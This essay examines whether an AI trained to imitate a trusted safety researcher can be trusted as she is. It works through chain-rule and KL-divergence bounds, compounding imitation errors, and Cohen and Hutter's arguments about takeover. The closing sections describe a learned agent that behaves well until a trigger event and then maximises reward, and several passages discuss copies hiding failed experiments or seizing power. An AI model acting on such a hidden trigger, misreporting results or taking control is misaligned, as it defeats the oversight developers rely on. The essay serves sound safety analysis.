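# Whether an Imitation of a Trusted Researcher Inherits That Person's Trustworthiness

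## What is proposed, and what do we trust when we trust a researcher?

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and cause no serious harm. As these systems grow more capable, developers expect to have them do more of this research, and will need some reason to believe the results. One proposal is to train a model to imitate a researcher whom colleagues already know to be honest and sensible, and then rely on the model's work as one would rely on hers. We call the researcher the original and the model the copy.

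People want to hand safety work over to AI mostly because they lack time. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to do this once AI starts to improve itself. Otherwise, they fear, humanity will be "left in the dust", in the phrase of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may be a huge job, and that human researchers are slow and scarce.

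The developer wants the AI to do research that the developer does not know how to do. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, the safety researcher Josh Clymer sums up the worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that a model trained on your opinions of what good research looks like will reproduce your mistakes. He argues that a developer can instead train agents to imitate the process by which people improve their opinions. Imitation is attractive here because the standard is a person's way of working, so nobody has to grade the finished answer.

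Clymer gave the idea its most concrete form in 2025, in a proposal for safely "passing the buck" to AI. Suppose, he wrote, that a developer trains a system to simulate particular people on its safety teams; his examples are Collin Burns and Ryan Greenblatt. The simulated researchers run thousands of experiments and pile up the equivalent of several years of human work. Their task is to find out whether the developer should hand the rest of AI development to some other AI system. In the end they say yes, and they judge that more work would hardly change their minds. The developer then does what they recommend. If the simulations are faithful, Clymer reasons, the developer already has whatever the real people could have achieved and gains little by asking them to do it all again. (He has also sketched how such agents might build successors that work for longer and longer stretches, from three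 simulated months up to decades.)

The inference fits in one line: the researcher is trustworthy, the copy acts as the researcher would, so the copy is trustworthy.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, argues that simulated researchers will do no worse than the real ones would have done. He ranks simulating researchers as the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", then spends most of his post on what could go wrong. He notes that "simulate" could mean reproducing the workings of a researcher's mind, which is brain emulation, or training a machine-learning system to predict what the researcher would write. He says people usually mean prediction, and Clymer's proposal is also of this kind, since Clymer speaks of training a system.

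### How a developer would make an imitator

The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting some people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and letting them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and whatever reaches them between keystrokes is an observation. A learning algorithm then searches for their policy, meaning the probability that they take each possible action given everything that has happened so far. Once the developers are satisfied, they stop the learning and run many copies of the policy, each much faster than a person thinks. The post assumes unlimited computing power and notes that real developers would have to approximate.

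The natural approximation today is a language model. A developer would start from a base model, one that has learned only to predict text, and continue its training on a record of the original: her papers, notes, code, messages, perhaps her keystrokes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next fragment of a word), and the training score, called log loss, depends on the probability it gave to what she really wrote:

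L = − Σ log q(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is what the original researcher did at step t, hₜ is everything that came before, and q is the model's probability. With logarithms to base 2, a word she actually used adds 1 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 6.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to lower the total over the record, which produces an imitator.

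To run the imitator, the developer supplies a new situation as the history, draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds that word to the history and repeats. After a few thousand steps, most of the history is the imitator's own output.

Log loss has no term for honesty or good sense. It penalizes the model for every bad prediction about the person, so her spelling habits and blunders count along with her choice of experiments. One commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* asked how to get a predictor to concentrate on a person's values and strategic reasoning rather than her quirks and error tendencies. The reply was that the model only has to cover the scenarios its humans will actually be in. That is a fair reply for routine work, but it helps less with research, which aims to go where nobody has been.

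### Imitators and assistants

The AI assistants that most people use are not imitators in this sense. Their makers train a base model further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, for example by winning a human rater's approval or producing a program that passes its tests. The standard is no longer any particular person's record. If the model produces an answer that no human would have given, and the answer scores well, training makes that answer more likely.

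The middle step of the inference is that the copy acts as the original would, and RL removes the training pressure that gave us reason to believe this. An argument for trusting a pure imitator, however good, therefore does not carry over to an assistant further trained with RL. Failures in assistants also don't automatically count against pure imitators. If an assistant has learned to game its tests, that is weak evidence against an imitator that never trained on tests.

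*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how far post-training moves models away from people. It uses transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and scores open models by how much probability they gave to what each participant actually did. Base models beat their own post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gaps were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, where researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. In the Qwen family, though, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Reasoning tasks showed one of the widest gaps, and Binz and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers overwrites human biases that the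 base model had picked up. If so, post-training improves a model's reasoning while making it a less accurate copy of a person. Where an imitation departs from the researcher it copies, the change can be an improvement, but her record is no longer evidence that it is.

Further training need not have this effect. The same team tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, and it predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training. What counts is the target of the training. (These were people doing psychology tasks, of course, and the scores do not measure whether a model keeps one expert's honesty.)

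In discussing his proposal, Clymer said that agents will probably get most of their ability from reward on tasks with checkable answers, and then be tuned a little on work that is hard to check. Such an agent could sound like the researcher it imitates and still choose differently.

The work closest to copying real researchers has had little success. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and sorted each person's papers by topic. They then asked models to describe how that person would approach a problem from his or her newest topic, using only the older papers. Three doctoral students judged 100 cases per setting. They found that the researcher's way of thinking carried over in none of the cases for a large Qwen model and in 2% for GPT-5.1. When the models also got papers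 from the newest topic, the figures were 1% and 4%. The team also trained two small models directly on the researchers' papers. The models' wording moved closer to the originals', but automated scores for way of thinking rose only slightly or fell.

These numbers don't deserve much weight. The judges agreed only moderately, stronger models have come out since, and a published paper's introduction is a tidied-up account of someone's thinking. A keystroke record might work much better, but nobody appears to have tried using a researcher's.

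*MirrorMind* (2025) presents agents that simulate individual scientists without training a model on them. The system stores a scientist's papers as searchable passages, adds summaries of how the scientist's interests shifted over the years, and has a language model write a profile of the scientist's concepts and reasoning style, which goes into the agent's instructions. Such an agent may be useful, but its policy was not trained with log loss on the scientist's record, so the case for imitators does not apply to it. There is also reason to doubt that a description can substitute for a copy. When Binz and colleagues told models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, the models' predictions of that participant's responses hardly changed.

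### What the trust is made of

Even if a developer had a faithful imitator in the strict sense, it would still be worth asking what the developer trusted about the original researcher, because "trustworthy" can mean at least four things.

An honest researcher reports what she believes, with the confidence she really has, including the failed run that spoils the paper. Her goals matter because the developer needs her to want a safe system more than a quick publication or a pleased boss. Judgment is deciding well when nothing settles the question, for example which experiment to run, whether a result is too good to be true, or when to stop and ask somebody. The developer also relies on her knowledge, much of which she has never written down.

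Researchers are often trustworthy in one of these ways but not another. A scrupulously honest chemist may be unable to tell whether a statistical argument is sound, and an excellent judge of experiments may work for a competitor.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a plan for leaving safety work to AI systems, divides the requirements into alignment, which roughly covers honesty and goals, and a capability profile, which covers judgment and knowledge. It proposes aiming for AIs that match top human experts in ability, wisdom and judgment, and that work about as hard on the problem as those experts do. Wisdom here includes reasoning well where there is little or no feedback. Redwood Research also concedes that today's top experts disagree strongly about what should be done. Trusting an expert's judgment therefore means expecting her mistakes to be those of a competent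 person who is trying, rather than expecting her to be right.

Clymer uses "trustworthy" more narrowly. He calls a system trustworthy if its behaviour in evaluations represents its behaviour in deployment in every respect that is critical for safety, and he treats competence as a separate condition. This is a sensible property to test for in a machine, but people usually mean more than this when they say they trust a colleague.

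### What vetting is evidence of

Nobody directly observes a researcher's knowledge, honesty, goals or judgment, so an employer infers them from interviews, work tests, references and a track record that may go back decades. Questioning reveals knowledge fairly quickly. Honesty is harder to assess, because the evidence comes only from situations where the researcher would have gained by lying and somebody could check afterwards. Goals become visible when the researcher has to give something up for them. Judgment can be assessed once the results of decisions are known, which in safety research can take years.

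The employer has a record of how this person behaved in the situations she has met, at human speed and among colleagues. Clymer's proposal changes all of those conditions. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* shared the concern that humans are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case an accurate imitation of them is not safe there either. A vetted researcher may never have had sole charge of something on which a great deal depended, and she has certainly never learned that she is software. Redwood Research thinks AIs of expert ability might run more than 30 times faster than people, and at 30 times human speed a year's work takes about 12 days. Colleagues would then have only a few days to notice a bad idea that a person would have developed over a winter.

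The colleagues also matter because they are responsible for some of a researcher's good conduct. Reviewers catch her errors, and managers, employment contracts and the law discourage the worse things she might do. Clymer notes that asking how trustworthy human staff are quickly leads to asking about the institutions that hold them to account.

Vetting also relies on knowledge that isn't in any personnel file. If a woman has admitted her mistakes in three jobs, an employer expects her to do so in a fourth, because the employer has a lifetime's experience of how consistently people behave. Nobody has that experience with copies. Clymer accepts this point and says that checks on AI should probably be much stricter than those on humans.

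For trust in the original to extend to the copy, then, something has to be true of each of the four parts:

- Honesty passes to the copy if it reports what its own evidence supports, as she reported what she believed, and goes on doing so where the record contains no example of her being tempted.
- Her goals pass if whatever drives the copy leads it to the choices she would make, even at a speed, in numbers and with powers that she never had.
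- For judgment, the copy has to decide as she would on problems she never worked on. On the ones she has already solved, nobody needs it.
- Knowledge passes only if the copy has what her conclusions rested on, including the part she never wrote down, or else notices the gap where she would have noticed it.

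## Why would a perfect copy be as trustworthy as the person?

If an imitator's policy were the same as the researcher's in every situation, a developer could trust it as much as her. This follows from the chain rule of probability, without any theory of minds or machines. Under the chain rule, the probability of a sequence of events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

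As in the formula for log loss, aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything that came before it, and q is the copy's policy. Write p for the original's policy. After each action an observation oₜ comes back from the world, perhaps the output of an experiment or a colleague's email, and μ is the probability of that observation given the history and the action. When the original does the work, the probability of a whole history is

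P(history) = ∏ p(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The sign ∏ means multiplying over all the steps. Each step contributes two numbers: how likely she was to do what she did, and how likely the world was to respond as it did. Put the copy in her chair, and only her number changes:

Q(history) = ∏ q(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Now assume that q(a | h) = p(a | h) for every action a and every history h. Each factor in the second product equals the matching factor in the first, so every history is exactly as likely with the copy as with her:

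Q(history) = P(history)

An event E, such as "someone buries a failed experiment", is just the set of histories in which it happens. Its probability is the sum of theirs, so it is also the same for both:

Q(E) = Σ Q(history) = Σ P(history) = P(E)

Suppose one experiment in ten fails in a way that spoils a paper, and the researcher hides one such failure in twenty. The chance of a hidden failure per experiment is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, for both her and the copy.

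The argument holds whatever E is, whether a discovery, a fraud, or something nobody thought to list. It also holds however the copy works inside. "Every history" includes those in which the copy could get away with betraying its makers. People often fear that an AI system might behave well under observation and then betray its makers once it could get away with it, but such a system is not an exact copy unless the original would betray them too.

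### Who has argued this way

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) sets up the problem similarly. The person and the world may both change over time, and neither is ever reset. The goal is an imitator that leads to much the same events as would have happened if the person had been acting throughout.

John Wentworth makes an informal version of this argument when he claims that simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones. He grants that the people being mimicked may not be perfectly aligned, but says the result is "as aligned as our alignment researchers were going to be anyway". This comparison does not show that the researchers' own work would have been good enough. He also assumes throughout that training yields a system that actually pursues mimicry rather than some other goal.

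In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main advantage, he writes, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. Christiano still thinks the approach is seriously flawed, because realistic systems won't be able to mimic a person exactly in any rich domain.

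In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind apply the idea to the worst case, human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept that outcome if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an "extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell from one. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so they will probably not do this.

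That argument doesn't need exact equality, so it is more useful than the chain rule for systems that somebody might build. But it covers much less, because a copy could fake a result, or recommend handing AI development to the wrong successor, and still be an excellent imitation of a human being. Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper rebutting scenarios in which some process inside the imitator takes over its behaviour. The chain rule needs no such rebuttals because it assumes that no takeover has happened.

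### Histories she never met

The equality has to hold on every history, but a developer can compare the copy with the original only on histories the original has actually been through. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use a toy example to show how much this leaves undetermined. A travel agent picks restaurants for three clients. For each client she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and she says yes to each with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. Twelve numbers with three possible values each therefore describe her policy completely, which gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible policies.

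If the record covers only the first client, then even if it determines those four numbers exactly, 3⁸ = 6,561 policies fit it equally well, and they disagree about the other two clients. A real researcher faces far more than three situations, and the ones that matter most for safety are almost by definition missing from her record.

An employer fills such gaps from long experience of how consistent people are. A learning algorithm also needs some assumption to fill them, and may well have a good one, but then the trust depends on how well the algorithm generalises, which the chain rule does not address. A developer also cannot simply replace "equal" with "close". Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an RL agent close to a learned model of a trusted policy is not a reliable safeguard.

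### What would she do in the copy's place?

The notation treats p(a | h) as a definite number for every h, which is reasonable when h describes an ordinary day. Christiano suggests giving it a more general meaning by imagining that the person operates the AI by remote control, with her outputs in exactly the AI's format. She will have information that the AI lacks, such as what she can see from her window, so the predictor has to guess her behaviour from the sensor readings it gets.

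This definition works as long as somebody could, at least in principle, put her at the controls. But consider a copy that has worked for four hundred hours without a break. The original would collapse if she tried this, so the developer wants to know what she would do if she never got tired, and no such version of her has ever existed. It is not obvious that there is a fact about whether a tireless version of her would be as patient as she is, or would still ask colleagues for advice if every reply seemed to take a week. A developer who trains a copy for such conditions is in practice choosing an answer, perhaps without noticing.

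One commenter under Wentworth's post proposed avoiding much of this by having the simulated researcher repeat the same day, with no memory of earlier rounds but a written record of the work done in them. Each history is then a single day spent with a long file of notes, which a real person can experience. The commenter adds that the AI can occasionally ask the real researcher the same question to check that its predictions are still accurate. This seems the best available answer to the problem of long work, though the simulated researcher would lose each night whatever she had learned but could not write down, so she could not build up that kind of knowledge over months.

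### Total power

People have experienced something like greater speed and stamina, but nothing like control over everyone else, which is a problem for Cohen and Hutter's argument. After Vasco Grilo (2024) posted a link to the paper, then a preprint, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter agreed with its conclusion but called the reasoning weak. The commenter wrote that no human has ever taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to. That history is evidence about people's ability, but very little evidence about their will. We have "zero data", in the commenter's words, on what people would do if they suddenly had such power.

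Grilo replied that people gain power gradually, that more wealth brings diminishing returns, and that very few people would want, say, ten trillion dollars without the broad consent of others. Grilo argued that a good imitator would behave the same way and never get near total control. The commenter, however, would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted the money on those terms, provided they could actually spend it. Neither offered evidence beyond a general sense of what people are like.

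The objection mainly weakens the claim about control. The two largely agreed about extinction. The commenter was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people would not want it, but thought this was a weak basis for a prediction so far outside experience. So Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction probably holds for most originals. But it leaves a good deal of room for a copy that merely takes more than its share, which matters to someone hoping to trust a copy with research.

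The objection weakens the premise that the original would be trustworthy if she could seize power. It does not affect the chain rule, since an exact copy would seize power with the same probability as the original in the same situation. The commenter thought imitators were safe because they would not have godlike powers. That is some comfort with one copy working at human speed, but less with thousands of fast copies meant to achieve what their original could not.

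### A world that treats them alike

The same μ appears in both products. If the world responds differently to the copy than to the person, outcomes can differ even though the two policies are identical.

Suppose the original researcher makes a serious mistake in 2% of her analyses, and her colleagues catch nine in ten of those mistakes. Then 0.2% of her analyses go out with a serious mistake. An exact copy also makes serious mistakes in 2% of its analyses, but it produces so many analyses that the colleagues can only skim them, and they catch three mistakes in ten. Now 1.4% go out with a serious mistake, seven times the original rate, even though the copy behaves exactly as she would.

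Enemies can also treat a copy differently. A con artist who wants to deceive the researcher gets one or two attempts before she grows suspicious. If he steals the copy, he can try a thousand approaches, each on a run with no memory of the others, and use the one that works.

The difference in surroundings can also help. The ideal form of Wentworth's proposal puts simulated researchers in a stable, research-friendly environment for a long time, which is more than most researchers get. Either way, the developer has to assess the copy's surroundings separately, because a finding that its policy matches the person's doesn't cover them.

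The argument also depends on treating trust as a matter of behaviour. With a perfect copy, the same things will happen with the same probabilities as with the person, which is enough for someone who only wants to know what will happen. Some people think that trusting a person involves more than predicting her, for instance being able to hold her to account, and the equations don't represent this.

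### Her flaws come too

If all the premises hold, the copy is as honest as the original and shares any tendency she has to cheat. Suppose she is a very good researcher who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating on any project where cheating would benefit her. If she meets 30 such projects in her career, the chance that she ever cheats is about 3%, so she will most likely retire with a clean record.

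Now run copies of her on 10,000 such projects. The expected number of dishonest acts is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

If a researcher fails on 1 project in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure passes one half at about 700 projects, and the expected number over 10,000 projects is 10. Copies of one person may well fail together, in which case the expected number is still 10 but the failures are clustered. Wentworth's comparison still holds, since 10,000 projects done by people exactly like the researcher would go no better. But no employer has ever had one person do 10,000 projects, so the researcher's employer never had to care about a rate of 1 in 1,000.

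Vetting cannot reliably detect such a low rate either. Even a researcher who cheated ten times as often, at one temptation in a hundred, would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 temptations without cheating.

Is 1 in 1,000 too pessimistic for a real scientist? The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed academics of every rank and field about the previous three years. For its two most sensitive questions, on fabrication and falsification, the survey used a randomized response method. Chance partly determines each person's answer, so no single "yes" is a confession, and the researchers correct for chance across the whole group. Of the 6,813 people who completed the survey, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated data or results,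 4.2% had falsified them, and 8.3%, or one in twelve, had done at least one of the two (uncertainty range 6.2% to 10.3%).

Lesser failings were far more common. About half of the respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices, and 17% said they frequently wrote too little in their papers about a study's flaws. That last habit may be the more worrying one for a developer who wants candid reports from a copy.

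The survey's results call for caution because only about 21% of the people invited responded at the institutions where the team could calculate a response rate, and the team could not check whether respondents were typical. Other surveys give lower figures. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, a later study of the Dutch code of conduct, cites meta-analyses in which 2% to 3% of researchers admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and 14% to 30% had observed it in colleagues, though several people can notice the same culprit.

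The Dutch survey also counted people, while the calculation above needs a rate per project. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, say that the literature on questionable practices often confuses the two kinds of figure. Converting one into the other requires a guess. If each Dutch respondent had worked on ten projects in the three years, and each offender had lapsed only once, the rate would be about 8 per 1,000 projects. That is an average over all respondents and projects, including projects with little temptation, and a carefully chosen researcher is presumably better than average. Still, 1 in 1,000 looks like a fairly generous assumption.

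Gopalakrishna and colleagues also found that respondents who thought reviewers were more likely to detect questionable practices reported less misconduct. An increase of one standard deviation in this perceived likelihood was associated with about 38% lower odds of misconduct. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and honest people may have more faith in reviewers. But if fear of detection keeps some researchers honest, an exact copy that expects nobody to check its work will cheat as often as the original would if they expected the same.

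## How close must an imperfect copy be?

No training procedure will give a copy exactly the researcher's policy, so the chain-rule argument never applies exactly to a real imitator. A developer has to ask how far the copy's policy is from the researcher's, and what that distance implies about the chance of something terrible.

The usual yardstick is KL divergence. As before, P(history) is the probability of a whole history when the original does the work, and Q(history) is its probability when the copy does. The divergence from her to the copy over the run is

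D = Σ P(history) · log [ P(history) / Q(history) ]

The sum covers every possible history. Each term compares her probability of producing that history with the copy's, and weights the comparison by her probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the copy were half as likely as she is to produce each history she produces, D would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

P and Q are both products over the steps. The world's part, μ, is the same in both and cancels, and the logarithm turns what remains into a sum:

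D = Σₜ average of log [ p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Each step's divergence is averaged over the histories the researcher would produce, so the per-step divergences add up. A copy that diverges from her by 0.0001 nats per step diverges by 0.1 nats over 1,000 steps and by 100 nats over a million.

Training on log loss reduces D, because a model's average log loss on her work equals D plus a term for how unpredictable she would be even to a perfect model, and training can't change that term. But the developer sees only the total. If a model's loss on a fresh stretch of her work is 2,000 nats, D might be 0 or 10 nats, and the developer couldn't tell which.

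### What a given divergence allows

Suppose E is something the original would never do, such as deleting the evidence of a failed safety test. Then P(E) = 0, and every history she could produce lies outside E. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

−D = Σ P(history) · log [ Q(history) / P(history) ] ≤ log Σ Q(history)

where both sums cover only the histories she could produce. The copy gives those histories a total probability of at most 1 − Q(E), because none of them is in E. So −D ≤ log (1 − Q(E)), which rearranges to

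Q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−D)

With 0.0001 nats per step over 1,000 steps, D is 0.1 and the ceiling is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. That is a weak assurance from a copy that seems very good, and 1,000 steps is only a page or two of text if each step is a fragment of a word. A developer who wants the probability below one in a million needs D of about 0.000001 for the whole run, so the copy must be 100,000 times closer at each step.

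The ceiling changes little if she would do E very rarely rather than never. If she would do it on one run in a thousand, the same D of 0.1 gives a ceiling of about 10.0%.

The ceiling is a worst case, in which all of the copy's divergence comes from E and it matches her in everything else. A real imitator's divergence presumably comes mostly from commas and word choice, so its chance of doing E could be many times lower. But D combines all the errors into one number, so we can't tell from a low D which errors the copy makes.

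In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter argued that imitations accurate enough to be safe are a much smaller target than human-level AI in general, and would take more data and computing power to achieve. The reply was that moderate errors about human values are not particularly dangerous, whereas modelling humans as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, and that an imitation would have to be very unlike a person to rebel while everyone was fairly content. That seems right about rebellion, but leaving a failed run out of a report is much closer to ordinary human conduct, and a fairly small modelling error could produce it.

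### Why log loss is so lenient

Suppose that at one step the imitator gives a 1% probability to something the researcher would never do, and divides the other 99% among her real options in the right proportions. Whatever she does, the imitator gave it 99% of the probability it should have, so its log loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, higher than a perfect model's. Now suppose that she does something half the time and the imitator gives it a 1% probability. Each time she does it, the imitator's log loss is log 50, or about 3.9 nats, higher than a perfect model's.

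Log loss penalises a model heavily for giving low probability to what the researcher did, but hardly at all for giving probability to what she would never do. Her record contains none of the forbidden acts, so giving them probability increases the loss only by taking a small share of probability from everything else.

The reverse divergence, from the copy to the original, treats these errors very differently:

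Σ Q(history) · log [ Q(history) / P(history) ]

If the copy gives any probability to a history that is impossible with the researcher, the reverse divergence is infinite, because its formula divides by her probability of that history, which is zero. A copy with a finite reverse divergence therefore never does anything she would never do. A finite reverse divergence gives less protection against acts that are very rare for her. If she would do something once in a billion runs, a copy with a reverse divergence of 0.1 nats could still do it on about 0.7% of runs.

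A developer would much rather train on the reverse divergence, but computing it requires the probability that the researcher would take each action the copy proposes. The record contains only what she did, and no one can report that she would have sent a given email with probability 0.003. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on RL that an imitator that learns from examples can only be counted on to make the more lenient forward divergence small.

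### Small mistakes that lead to bigger ones

An imitator learns from situations created by the researcher's decisions, but it acts in situations created by its own. After one odd decision, it faces a history unlike anything in her record, so it has fewer relevant examples to guide it and is more likely to make another.

An imitator's mistake can lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can make errors grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator errs once in 10,000 steps in familiar situations, and the task has 1,000 steps. If it recovered from each error immediately, it would average 0.1 errors per run. If its first error instead ruined every remaining step, about one run in ten would go wrong, with about 500 bad steps in each. That averages about 50 bad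 steps per run, and doubling the task's length would roughly quadruple the average.

To fix this, they trained the learner over several rounds, starting with the expert in control and gradually handing over to the learned policy, so that the learner practised in situations it had caused. This made the growth linear in settings where a mistake can be corrected afterwards. They tested the method on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

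For years researchers treated the quadratic growth as the standard result of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of it comes from how researchers had counted errors. They instead count a whole run as wrong if the copy departs from the expert anywhere in it. The copy and the expert share the same history until the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting, and the copy's later mistakes cannot make the run count as any worse. They used this to prove that, for an imitator trained on log loss, the number of recorded runs needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

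Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model can represent her policy exactly, and that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copy and expert did not widen as the tasks got longer. The text generation results were mostly similar but less clear.

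A researcher does not meet the condition of always doing the same thing, since she might word the same email differently each time. For experts whose behaviour varies, Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth returns in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert during training. It disappears again when mistakes are easy to recover from, as in some research, where a lab can rerun a botched experiment. But a developer who has acted on a bad recommendation about which system should take over AI development may not get another try.

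The ceiling of 1 − e^(−D) already allows for drift, because it covers the whole run, however strangely the copy behaves in unfamiliar situations. But drift makes the worst case harder to dismiss, because her record does very little to constrain the copy in those situations.

### An imitator that asks the person

The theory of compounding errors also mostly assumes tasks that start afresh. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that a learner driver who gets a new car after every crash is in that position, and a sales representative whose client has walked away is not. Their imitator is meant for worlds like the sales representative's, which never reset. It works like this:

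1. The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the person's policy, each with a weight for how plausible it is in advance.
2. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to her action, and rescales. Hypotheses that predicted her well gain weight.
3. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps a shortlist. A hypothesis stays on the list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller α makes for a longer list.
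4. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the shortlist gives to that action.
5. It acts with those probabilities. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and with the probability left over the imitator asks the person to choose.

Suppose that an experiment has given a surprising result and two hypotheses about the original are on the shortlist.

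| What happens next | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | The imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it again | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Write it up now | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ask her | | | 0.3 |

If hypothesis A is true, the researcher would write the result up at once 10% of the time. The imitator does so on its own 10% of the time. It asks her in another 30% of cases, and she chooses to write the result up in a tenth of those, which brings the total to 13%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with her alone. If the true hypothesis gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it, even if other hypotheses allow it.

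Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that this imitator asks less and less often over time, and that an event extremely unlikely with the person in charge throughout remains unlikely with the imitator. Both results require the true hypothesis to be in the original list, and the second also requires it to stay on the shortlist. The chance that it stays there forever is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that chance is at least 99.9%.

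In the travel agent example, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which brought a request for a restaurant. It asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of requests, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The imitator achieved this by being careful. For example, after 1,000 steps of one run, its shortlisted hypotheses gave probabilities from 11% to 44% for one particular set of choices for the second client, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

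The theorem on unlikely events is much weaker than this performance suggests. With the settings of the travel agent example, its upper bound on the probability that the imitator causes an event is below 100% only if the agent herself would cause that event with a probability under about e^(−6×10¹⁹). In practice, the theorem guarantees only that the imitator won't do things she would never do, though that is still much more than log loss guarantees.

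Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the hypotheses will often not include the real person, since a computational model of a person never matches her exactly. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it. A developer also has to choose α well below w without knowing w. Like the chain-rule argument, the guarantee about events assumes that the world responds to the imitation and the person in the same way. Nobody has found a practical way to run the method at the scale of a language model.

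The researcher also has to stay available. The imitator asks for help less often over time but may never stop, and it asks when the work is unfamiliar, as most important research is. If a copy works 30 times as fast as she does and she takes an hour to answer, it could have done 30 hours of her work while it waited. If a developer runs thousands of copies, she could easily spend all day answering them.

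### Adding reward, with the imitator as a leash

An imitator can be trained further with RL in the hope that it will get better results than the person it copies while still acting recognisably like her. The training rewards good results but limits how far the system can move from its starting policy. Cohen and colleagues call the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", and their 2025 paper explains why it breaks down when the limit is measured from a model of the person.

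Developers sensibly limit the divergence from the RL agent to the imitator. This is the strict direction, because the agent cannot take any action that the imitator has no chance of taking. Other measures work less well. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer instead limits total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, then only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the imitation is perfect.

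Keeping an agent close to a good imitator does not guarantee that it stays close to the researcher being imitated. The constraint on the agent heavily penalizes acts the imitator would almost never do, but log loss only lightly penalizes the imitator for occasionally doing things the researcher would never do. Suppose the researcher would never do some act, and the imitator and the agent each do it with probability 1%. The divergence from agent to imitator is zero, and the divergence from researcher to imitator is about 0.01 nats, so the imitator scores very well on log loss. But the divergence from agent to researcher is infinite.

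The paper's main theorem implies that this is worse for a capable agent. The theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the original will behave as she always has until her laboratory first opens an office abroad, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. If the laboratory has never had an office abroad, her record fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the hypothesis that she will carry on as before, and more evidence from before the opening would not help to distinguish them.

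The odd hypotheses start with less weight because they take longer programs, but not much less. The instruction "maximise reward" and the description of the event are both short. If the two add 20 binary digits, the odd hypotheses keep a share of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward for the rest of its existence incurs a single penalty of at most about 14 nats, regardless of how long it runs or the person's character.

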